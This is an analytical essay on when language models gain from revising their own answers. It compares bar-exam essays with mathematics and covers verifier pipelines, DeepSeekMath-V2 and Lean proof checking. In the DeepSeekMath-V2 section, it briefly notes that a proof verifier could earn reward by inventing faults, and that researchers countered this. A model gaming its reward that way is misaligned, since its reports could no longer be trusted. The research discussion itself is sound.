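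Extra text also seldom lowers an essay's score. If the model adds a needless paragraph about noisy neighbours, it loses no marks on a checklist of points to cover. The items for the question about Belle's land are mostly of this kind. Some items for other questions do penalise what a response includes. One for the statistics question requires the response to avoid circular reasoning, and one for the ecology question requires it to exclude every wrong combination.

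Essays have a smaller advantage under Pass, however, because an essay that lacks three separate points needs three additions to pass, but a derivation with one wrong step needs only one repair, which may also correct every later item. If a model has a 40% chance of adding each missing point, it will add all three only 6.4% of the time. A model that repairs a single wrong step 10% of the time would complete more answers. Essays should therefore gain more than derivations under Pass only if many essays are one or two points short, or if the model is far better at adding points than at correcting steps.

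Claude's results show little sign that it broadly improved its law essays. Its Acc rose by 0.3 points over the whole benchmark. If the entire rise came from law and the other fields stayed level, the average law essay gained 2.1 points, or about 0.3 of a checklist item. Across 142 essays, that is roughly 40 extra items, which would be enough to complete 11 essays that were already nearly complete. Claude could have added more in law only if its answers in other fields got worse.

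Replacing a wrong answer is hard for a model even after it has been told the answer is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer and four lines of reasoning, and asked them to pick the reasoning that led to that answer. The researchers then told the models which picks were wrong. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time.

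| Model | Wrong picks corrected after being told |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did better than guessing. Mistral and Llama did worse, perhaps because they often kept their first pick. A model that knows its essay is missing a paragraph mostly knows what to write, but it still has most of the problem to solve when it knows only that an option is wrong.

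### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of form from that of subject by asking the same questions in two forms. Six models, from the small SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each question once in writing and once by choosing from a list, then reviewed their answers five times. Some questions asked what a pronoun refers to, and others invited a common misconception. The reported percentages suggest there were 120 pronoun questions and 95 misconception questions.

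The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first answer to the fifth revision, averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Prompt | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Plain | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Pronouns | Step-by-step reasoning | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Pronouns | Self-consistency | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Misconceptions | Plain | −0.7 | +4.4 |
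| Misconceptions | Step-by-step reasoning | −2.3 | +5.3 |
| Misconceptions | Self-consistency | −2.5 | +2.5 |

Letting models write out their answers did not reliably make revision more helpful. On the misconception questions, multiple-choice answers gained more than written ones with every prompt. On the pronoun questions, which format gained more depended on the prompt, and most of the changes were one or two questions per model.

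Rahmani and colleagues describe written answers as improving quickly and then drifting into new errors, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly and tend to stay wrong if they start wrong. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which church all Mexicans belong to. It first wrote "The Roman Catholic Church" and withdrew this answer at its first revision. When it had to choose from a list, it moved from one wrong option to another and reached the right one only at the fifth revision.

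The averages fit the description less well. With the plain prompt, scores for written answers to the pronoun questions rose from 21.3% to 23.3% after two revisions, then fell to 21.7%. But scores for written answers to the misconception questions fell from 73.3% to 71.6% at the first revision and never returned to their starting level. Multiple-choice scores on those questions started at 57.5%, so they had more room to improve. The scoring methods also differed, since a program matched the chosen option to the key while language models judged the written answers.

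Stav and colleagues found the opposite pattern in short-answer and multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points on the short-answer questions and 1.8 points on the multiple-choice ones. Mistral Large gained 8.6 points on short-answer questions and lost 1.3 on multiple-choice. But the two sets contain different tasks, so the content may have caused the difference.

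Neither study tests essays. Written answers of a few words don't leave out points that a model could add when revising, so these results can't refute the idea that omissions are easier to repair. They do rule out the simpler explanation that revision works better whenever a model answers in its own words.

### Wide differences among single-answer tasks

Tasks with one correct answer vary widely in how they respond to revision, which suggests that the form of the answer is not the main cause of the differences between domains. When Stav and colleagues split BIG-Bench Extra Hard into 23 tasks, the average change ranged from a gain of 16.2 points to a loss of 4.3.

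| Task | Average gain | Reasoning required | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (working out who has what from clues) | +16.2 | 97 | 36 |
| Time arithmetic | +12.7 | 60 | 66 |
| Object counting | +10.1 | 34 | 70 |
| Multistep arithmetic | +6.1 | 94 | 50 |
| Geometric shapes | −2.1 | 90 | 32 |
| Sports questions | −2.5 | 33 | 17 |
| Movie recommendation | −4.3 | 12 | 8 |

The last two columns show how easy each task is to check and how much reasoning it needs, as rated out of 100 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing the tasks with one another. Tasks that were easier to check tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.65), as did those that needed more reasoning (0.54). The starting score was almost uncorrelated with the gain (0.05). But the ratings leave a lot unexplained. Zebra puzzles gained more than any other task, while geometric shapes lost accuracy despite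 having similar ratings.

Zebra puzzles and multistep arithmetic also require a series of steps in which one mistake can spoil the rest. A model can evidently correct its answer in some cases, by finding the mistake or solving the problem again. So the difficulty of replacing a wrong step can't be a general reason for small gains in mathematics.

The method of revision matters as well. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. The table shows average results for three methods used without outside information: Self-Refine, Chain-of-Verification and Reflexion. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. Reflexion normally relies on outside tools, but the researchers also tested it without them.

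| Questions | First answer | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6 | +22.1 | +18.9 | +0.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1 | +6.7 | +4.2 | −10.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | +5.3 | +5.8 | −18.8 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8 | +4.7 | +2.3 | −11.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −16.1 |

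On the same competition mathematics questions, the choice of method changed the result by almost 17 points. With Self-Refine, the gain differed by 21 points between science and common-sense questions, although neither required an essay. The science questions came from GPQA, which normally gives four options, so guessing should score 25%. The first score of 18.6% suggests that some answers failed for reasons such as their format, and revision may have recovered those answers without improving the reasoning.

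RefineBench uses the same method for every field, so a change of method can't explain the difference it found between law and mathematics. The method could still suit essays better than single answers. A prompt to "continue refining" if there is room for improvement may encourage the model to extend an essay, but it doesn't include an instruction to test each line of a calculation. Adding that instruction might narrow the gap. Tie and colleagues did not include essays, so their results can't show whether it would.

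### Open-ended tasks with nothing to add

Legal questions often call for judgement, which might be what makes the answers easier to revise. Tao and colleagues tested a task that calls for judgement but not for an essay. Five models estimated the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews, then gave a second rating after being shown their first. Human annotators without special expertise did the same.

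| | Error in film ratings, first | Error in film ratings, revised | Mathematics accuracy, first | Mathematics accuracy, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.06 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 2.02 | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 | 2.24 | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 | 1.94 | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 | 1.86 | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Human average | 2.43 | 2.00 | 83.0% | 88.0% |

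The error is the average squared distance from the true rating, so lower is better. Every model's ratings got worse, while its accuracy in mathematics barely changed. The human annotators improved at both rating and mathematics. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points of accuracy in mathematics.

Tao and colleagues repeated the test ten times and compared revised answers with fresh ones written without sight of the first. Revised film ratings were worse than fresh ones for all five models. In mathematics, four models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. The researchers conclude that the models mostly generate a new answer influenced by the old one rather than correct specific errors. On questions about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when starting afresh, a statistically significant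 difference that contradicts their statement that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt.

The prompt caused part of the damage to the film ratings. It presented the first rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged changes. When a neutral prompt asked the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings and the loss shrank, but it didn't disappear. So an answer isn't easy to improve just because it depends on judgement. A rating is a single number, so a model can revise it only by replacing it.

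An open-ended task can also leave little to add. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to be clear and fairly simple, with one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not copy or closely imitate a published test question.

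Only 59 of the 256 first attempts met all the rules. The models then reviewed why each of the other questions had failed and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the failed retries failed in the same way as before. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it was not part of the test, and chose it again on the second attempt.

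The 85.4% repeat rate is only about 11 points above chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common that retries would have repeated the original kind 74.7% of the time anyway. The gain is larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the models made new versions only of questions that had failed and so couldn't spoil a valid one. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written self-advice, which suggests that much of the gain came from having another try.

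The share of valid questions rose by 10.9 points when the models had to invent them, and by 31.3 points when they could look for existing trick questions from outside the test. Weatherhead and colleagues see the smaller gain on the first, more open version of the task as evidence that models struggle to keep to rules when a task has many possible answers.

These questions are open-ended, but their faults differ from gaps in an essay. A copied riddle is still copied however much text the model adds, and each of the three evaluator models could reject a question for breaking a single rule. These rules mostly penalize faults, whereas an essay checklist mostly gives credit for what is present. The results therefore fit the distinction between adding and replacing better than the one between open and closed tasks.

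Changing too much can also be a risk when no answer is clearly correct. In the game Codenames, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell. The other four models replaced between 38% and 85% of their clues, and all scored slightly higher after revision. A model that rewrites an essay from scratch at every turn could likewise drop arguments it had already made.

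### The humanities essays as a check

RefineBench has a second large group of essay questions, 185 in the humanities and social sciences. If the essay form were enough to produce large gains, those gains should appear there too.

Essays and single answers probably don't respond differently to revision. The chart of results by field has four groups for each of three models, which are law, mathematics with statistics, "STEM", and presumably the humanities. No gain outside law exceeded 4.6 points, so Claude gained at most 4.6 points on the humanities essays, compared with 7.8 in law. For Gemini, the difference between law and the humanities could be as small as 0.4 points.

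The humanities questions are an imperfect control because they have shorter checklists than the law questions and usually only one reference answer. Many also require the model to decide how several passages relate to one another. If it misreads a passage at the start, the mistake can affect the whole essay, much as a wrong equation can affect the rest of a solution. Revising such an essay may require replacing material as often as adding it.

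The essay form can't explain all of the gap between Claude's gains in law and mathematics, because Claude gained at least 3.2 points more in law than in the humanities, where it also wrote essays. That difference may come from something particular to bar exam essays and their grading, or from chance. The essay form could explain the rest of the gap, but only if Claude's humanities essays gained more than its mathematics answers. It could explain more of the gap for Gemini, whose gain in the humanities may have been almost as large as its gain in law.

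The form of the answer explains GPT-5's results least well, because GPT-5 gained more in mathematics than in law. Missing points are easy to add to an essay, which should have helped GPT-5 in law as well, unless it rarely detected them or its first essays had other faults. Some of its gain in mathematics may also come from answers it had no room to finish at turn 1.

Lee and colleagues could test the effect of form more directly with their existing data. Comparing the gains on free-form and exact-match questions within mathematics and statistics would hold the subject roughly constant. If the free-form proofs improved much more than the exact-match calculations, that would suggest form explains more of the law result. For the essays, they could count how many newly satisfied items came from added passages and how many from corrected ones.

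## Why another pass adds little in mathematics, and when it adds much

Doubt about whether language models can correct their own mathematics dates largely from 2023, when Huang and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each model answered a problem, reviewed its answer for faults, and then used the review to answer again. It could repeat the review once, and it was not told whether its answer was right. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 problems, and the other models answered 200 each.

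| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |

Every model scored lower after reviewing its answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the review prompt greatly affected the size of the loss, but no wording produced a gain. Llama 2 lost 18.5 points after one review with the default prompt and only 4 with a prompt to verify and explain its answer.

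The last column repeats the design of earlier studies, which used the answer key to decide when to stop and reported gains of about 7 points on these problems. The same design had produced a gain of about 15 points on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where it raises scores even more because the model can guess among the remaining options. GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of these five-option questions correctly. With the key, two more guesses among the options it hadn't tried would have fixed half of its mistakes and raised its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached. When it reviewed its answers once without the key, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

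These results settled the question for 2023 models, at least with the prompts Huang and colleagues used. Today's reasoning models rarely collapse this way, so something else must explain their small gains.

### Models that check while they work

A reasoning model has usually reviewed its solution before anyone asks it to. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model planted an error in them, for example by changing 1.5 to 15. The first model then continued from the altered text as though it had written the error itself.

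DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4% of the GSM8K problems normally and 89.3% with a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, also solved 96.4% normally but 43.1% with a planted error, and a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, planted errors lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than two points. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones because many contradict the wording of the problem. In one example, the planted text gave overtime pay as 1.5 times the normal rate when the question gave 1.2, and Llama detected the mismatch while generating its answer.

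If a model catches most of its mistakes while writing an answer, those left in the finished answer are mainly ones that its checks have already missed. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes that each check catches 90% of the time and 20 that each check catches 10% of the time. The first check catches 74 of the 100. A second check with the same catch rates finds only 9 of the remaining 26, and a third finds about 2 of the remaining 17. When the first check happens while the model is writing its first answer, researchers see only the later checks, which catch fewer mistakes.

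The 69.7% drop in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning after turn 1 of RefineBench suggests that later checks are also less careful in practice. In Lee and colleagues' example, the model has to find the expected number of balls dropped at random into three boxes until no two boxes hold the same number. By turn 3, DeepSeek-R1 was mainly checking whether the steps of its finished solution agreed with one another.

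A model that reads its solution that way will accept any solution whose first equation is wrong but whose later algebra is sound. Solving the problem again by a different route would be a stronger check. Only the gaps between the boxes matter here, so a few short equations give the answer, 57/14, or about 4.07 balls. A model could compare that with its earlier result, or with the first few cases worked out by hand.

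The 69.7% figure covers all the fields in RefineBench, so it helps explain why gains are small in general. It would explain why gains are smaller in mathematics than in law only if models check calculations more thoroughly than essays on their first attempt. That seems likely, because developers train reasoning models heavily on problems whose answers a program can grade.

### Room to improve

Some tests are too easy to show a gain from revision. Lee and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on MATH-500, where it already solved so many problems that revision could add little. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with thirty questions, the same model's answers improved as it revised them. An unaided second pass can therefore improve answers in mathematics, although with so few questions a visible rise may consist of only two or three problems.

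Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired few of their mathematics and statistics solutions on RefineBench, although both had plenty of incomplete ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had 187 complete answers out of 1,000 at turn 1. Even if all 187 had been in mathematics and statistics, it would have completed only 39% of the 484 questions in that group. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives at most 61%. RefineBench's stricter standard may be part of the reason for the small gains, since its checklists also cover the working, while AIME counts only the final number.

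### Whether the remaining errors are harder to fix

Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. His evidence comes from GSM8K-Complex, 500 GSM8K problems with at least two of these three features: a question longer than 100 characters, four or more calculation steps, and three or more different operations. Three models made 346 errors between them and tried to correct each one.

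| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Corrected in one revision | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |

The single revision is weak evidence for Li's accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the plausible range for its correction rate is wide, from 6% to 35%. With three more corrections, it would have matched GPT-3.5. A model that corrects 28% of its errors on average would still fix five or fewer out of 30 about 12% of the time.

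The three-round figures are much harder to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept finding right answers over repeated attempts, while DeepSeek added one to its total. We would expect this if the weaker models' errors were often slips that a fresh attempt avoids. But the models revised only wrong answers, so extra rounds could not turn right answers into wrong ones, and we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-3.5 would have gained overall had it also revised its right answers.

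Li's direct evidence about how deep the errors are is weaker. The models labelled their own mistakes, and 62% of GPT-3.5's were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Another 44% of DeepSeek's were misreadings of the problem, and 33% were faulty logic. Those percentages can't be shares of 30 errors, so the models must have labelled some other number, perhaps as few as nine. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of a strong model's "errors" than a weak model's, and revision wouldn't fix those.

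### Trying again and taking a vote

A second pass uses computing that could have gone to fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions, with a majority vote over independent answers. Debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total, while a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. The method starts with eight separate solutions to a problem. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites every solution, criticises it and corrects it. After the last round, the method returns the most common answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

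| Model | One answer | Vote among eight answers | Vote among eight refined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.6 |

The smallest model nearly doubled its score, but the comparison gives both methods the same number of starting solutions, not the same amount of computing. Voting needs eight calls to the model, while refinement needs 104. The computing differences that Bilal and colleagues report imply that refinement used roughly 6 times as much as voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and over 30 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They did not test voting with as much computing as refinement, but they have reason to think it would not catch up, because extra samples mostly repeat earlier ones. On AIME 2024, the average number of distinct lines of reasoning rose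 only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32.

Written critiques accounted for only 2.4 points of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28.6-point gain, since the model still reached 55.6% without the critique step. The rest came from reworking the solutions, and perhaps from finishing answers or putting them in a form that the scoring program could read.

One geometry problem shows that a correction may not follow the critique that prompted it. The model had reached the right angle, 28°, by a faulty argument. In its critique, it objected to the argument but proposed the equation 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make *x* negative. It then ignored the equation and rebuilt the solution with a sounder argument. Of the eight solutions to this problem, five ended at 28° and three at different wrong answers, including one that had been right until the last round. Bilal and colleagues found that individual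 corrections sometimes did more harm than good. The vote protected the final answer because the wrong solutions seldom agreed with one another.

### Separating the checker from the solver

Much larger gains have come from giving the checking its own step. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which each answer is a full proof. (This Huang is not the lead author of the 2023 study.) A single model plays every part:

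1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit it if the proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews the solution once and improves it.
3. In a separate prompt, it acts as an examiner. It checks the solution line by line and writes a report of the faults, without trying to fix them. It sorts them into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in the justification.
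4. It can review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The process accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The website MathArena also tested the pipeline with Gemini on a university contest. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. These comparisons did not use equal amounts of computing, but the low scores from 32 attempts suggest that more attempts would not have been enough to match the pipeline.

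Part of the benefit came from having more tokens for reasoning. Gemini could use at most 32,768, and it almost always ran out during its first attempt at an Olympiad problem. The second step gave it a new allowance of tokens, and Huang and Yang consistently saw the solutions improve at that step. GPT-5's unusual gain in mathematics on RefineBench, where the token limit was much lower, may have a similar cause.

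Unlike RefineBench's short message, the examiner's prompt requires a verdict on every step and presents the solution as a piece of work to grade. Both differences probably matter. In Tsui's experiments, models were much better at correcting an error in a user's message than the same error in their own text. Repeating the check helps too. If each check missed a particular flaw 30% of the time and the checks were independent, all five would miss it about 0.2% of the time. Real checks by one model are not independent, so a flaw the model doesn't understand could pass all five. Huang and Yang describe their examiner as quite reliable but give no measured error rate.

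### Training a model to check proofs

A model can also learn to check proofs. Training usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and that many proofs don't end in a number. The paper also reports that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

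The researchers built the verifier first. Mathematicians marked a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with small errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained the verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its mark, with more reward the closer the prediction was. The verifier could still earn reward by correctly predicting a low mark while inventing the faults, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that second checker, and the verifier's marks stayed just as accurate.

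Next they trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Its reward was:

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *q*

Here *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the model gives itself, and *q* is the quality of its self-assessment. If *q* is 1, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
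| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model receives a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it out, and the highest reward for fixing the flaw before it submits the proof. As the proofs improved, the verifier had to improve too. The researchers ran it many times on each new proof, used the second checker to confirm the faults it reported, and trained it on the resulting marks. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

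The finished model could revise a proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the average quality of its proofs, as marked by the researchers' own verifier, rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best using reports of their faults. Human experts marked the final results. The model solved five of the six Olympiad problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

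### How Lean finds an error

A trained verifier can still be wrong. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that risk by checking each step against fixed logical rules. The user enters one command at a time, and the program applies it, checks that it is valid and lists what remains to be proved (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, *Thinking Machines*, 2026).

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

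1. The model enters the statement, which Lean displays as the goal.
2. The model writes the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Lean accepts this and displays the remaining goal, which is to find a whole number *k* such that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*.
3. The model proposes *k* = *mn* and enters a command to finish by algebra. The command fails, and Lean displays the equation it could not prove, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*.
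4. The model replaces *mn* with *m* + *n*. The algebra now works, and no goals remain.

The error message shows the model that something is wrong and where, which it lacks in an unaided second pass. The model still has to think of the correction, *m* + *n*, itself, whereas RefineBench's lists of failed items often name the missing point or even the answer. A failed command doesn't mean that the claim is false, since the model may only have chosen a poor way to prove it.

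Lean also makes it easy to avoid losing a correct proof during revision. Once Lean accepts a proof, the process can stop or keep that version, so the losses in the gain formula fall to zero. The model can try thousands of bad revisions and waste only computing time.

Formalizing a proof in Lean takes a great deal of extra writing. Asperti and colleagues point out that even very careful proofs in ordinary language leave out many logical details that a formal version must include. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone has to do that separately.

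### The proofs of 2026

In early 2026, human experts still did much of the checking of research-level mathematics. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at problems from specialised areas of mathematics. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were very likely correct. By August, formal checking played a larger part. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean.

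In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company wrote out its results fully in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, published three results whose proofs Lean had verified. He held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

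In October, OpenAI released 377 more results, and in November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its estimated value, and many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Small gains from an unaided second pass therefore don't measure how good AI systems are at mathematics, since a system that checks its work before answering can have a gain of zero.

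Revision seems to have played different parts in these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), summarizing *Quanta Magazine*'s reporting, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A system given a single prompt may still write and reject many drafts before it replies. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account of how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, with a crucial suggestion from Claude late in the argument. The process he describes is very different from asking a model to look over its answer again.

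The final check is easier to describe. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the Lean community answered them within a day:

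- **Is the statement right?** Alpöge had used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had examined many times.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it, although it needed about 100 gigabytes of memory, and their exported proof files were identical.
- **Does it prove that statement?** A changed definition or an added assumption, hidden among millions of lines, could make a false proof pass. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a clean copy of the statement and found no difference.
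- **Could a bug in Lean be responsible?** Lean's core program had contained such a bug before. Several separately written checkers therefore examined the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One took under 28 minutes and another just over three.

These checks show that the finished proof is correct, however many mistakes came before it. We can't learn from them how often Claude fixed a draft or made it worse.

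On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft of a different proof appeared, by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. It had no Lean version. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. Models can evidently help find faults in a long argument written in ordinary language, but people still have to decide which reported faults are real.

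## Why revision can help in law

### What a bar essay asks for

A California Bar essay question describes a dispute in a few paragraphs and asks about the parties' claims, defences or remedies. Candidates have about an hour for each essay. Law schools teach a standard structure for the answer, known as IRAC, in which the candidate identifies an issue that the facts raise, states the legal rule, applies it to the facts, and concludes before moving to the next issue. According to the State Bar's instructions, an essay containing only conclusions will earn little credit.

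Human graders give each essay a single mark from 40 to 100, in steps of five, so a candidate can pass the exam with essays that miss some issues. Under RefineBench's Pass score, an essay fails if it misses even one item.

The question about Steve's lakefront land shows how the method works. One issue is whether Belle can get specific performance, a court order forcing Steve to sell. The rule is that a court can make this order if the contract is valid and definite, the buyer is ready to pay, and money would be a poor substitute. Applying the rule, a writer would point out that the law treats every piece of land as unique and that Belle still wants to buy, and would conclude that she will probably get the order. An essay could complete all four steps and still leave out Steve's defences.

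On a second reading, the model can find such gaps by looking for facts that its essay hasn't used, since examiners usually include a fact for a reason. The wrong road name in the contract raises the issue of correcting the document, and the threat to the oak trees raises the issues of an emergency order and a lower price. The model can also go through the law it has already mentioned. Long delay and unfair conduct are standard defences to specific performance, so an essay that discusses that remedy should normally consider them too.

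After each exam, the State Bar publishes selected answers, usually two per question, by candidates who received high marks. Lee and colleagues used these as reference answers. For example, a candidate's calculation of Belle's loss can become the item about damages of $150,000.

The candidates wrote under time pressure, so their answers can contain gaps and mistakes. The researchers' filter removed only items that a reference answer failed, so an item based on a candidate's legal mistake would remain unless someone noticed the mistake while editing the checklist. A model that adds a valid point during revision will probably get no credit for it if neither candidate raised it.

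### Three untested explanations

Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Several causes particular to legal essays could explain these gains, but researchers have not directly tested any of the three below on bar essays.

A bar essay has to cover many separate points, so a first draft may often miss some that the model can easily add when it revises.

The standard structure of a legal essay may work as a checklist. A model can check whether each issue has a rule, an application and a conclusion, even when the prompt gives no hints. Humanities essays have no equally fixed outline, and Claude gained less from revising those. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model to check the structure before it submits its first essay. If the explanation is right, first essays should improve and the gains from revision should shrink.

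**Models may check legal essays less thoroughly than calculations before first answering.** Legal essays have no answer key, so they are harder than calculations to use for training models to check their work. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that good examples of legal reasoning are too expensive to collect by hand in large numbers, and that selecting machine-written examples by their final verdict is too crude. This supports the idea that legal essays are harder to use in training, but it doesn't show that models check them less. To find out, researchers could count the checks in a model's reasoning before its first answer in each field.

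GPT-5 hardly improved its essays on the same questions, which is a problem for all three explanations if they rely on the field alone. Poor legal knowledge is unlikely to be why it improved so little. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on realistic legal and financial questions. On the hardest legal questions, the top model was either GPT-5 or the more powerful GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5 also led on the accuracy of its legal statements.

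GPT-5 may have fixed more omissions before it gave its first essay, or it may have been less likely to change an essay once it was finished. Lee and colleagues could tell these explanations apart by checking how much GPT-5 changed its law essays and which checklist items the revised essays still missed.

### A second look at the Japanese bar exam

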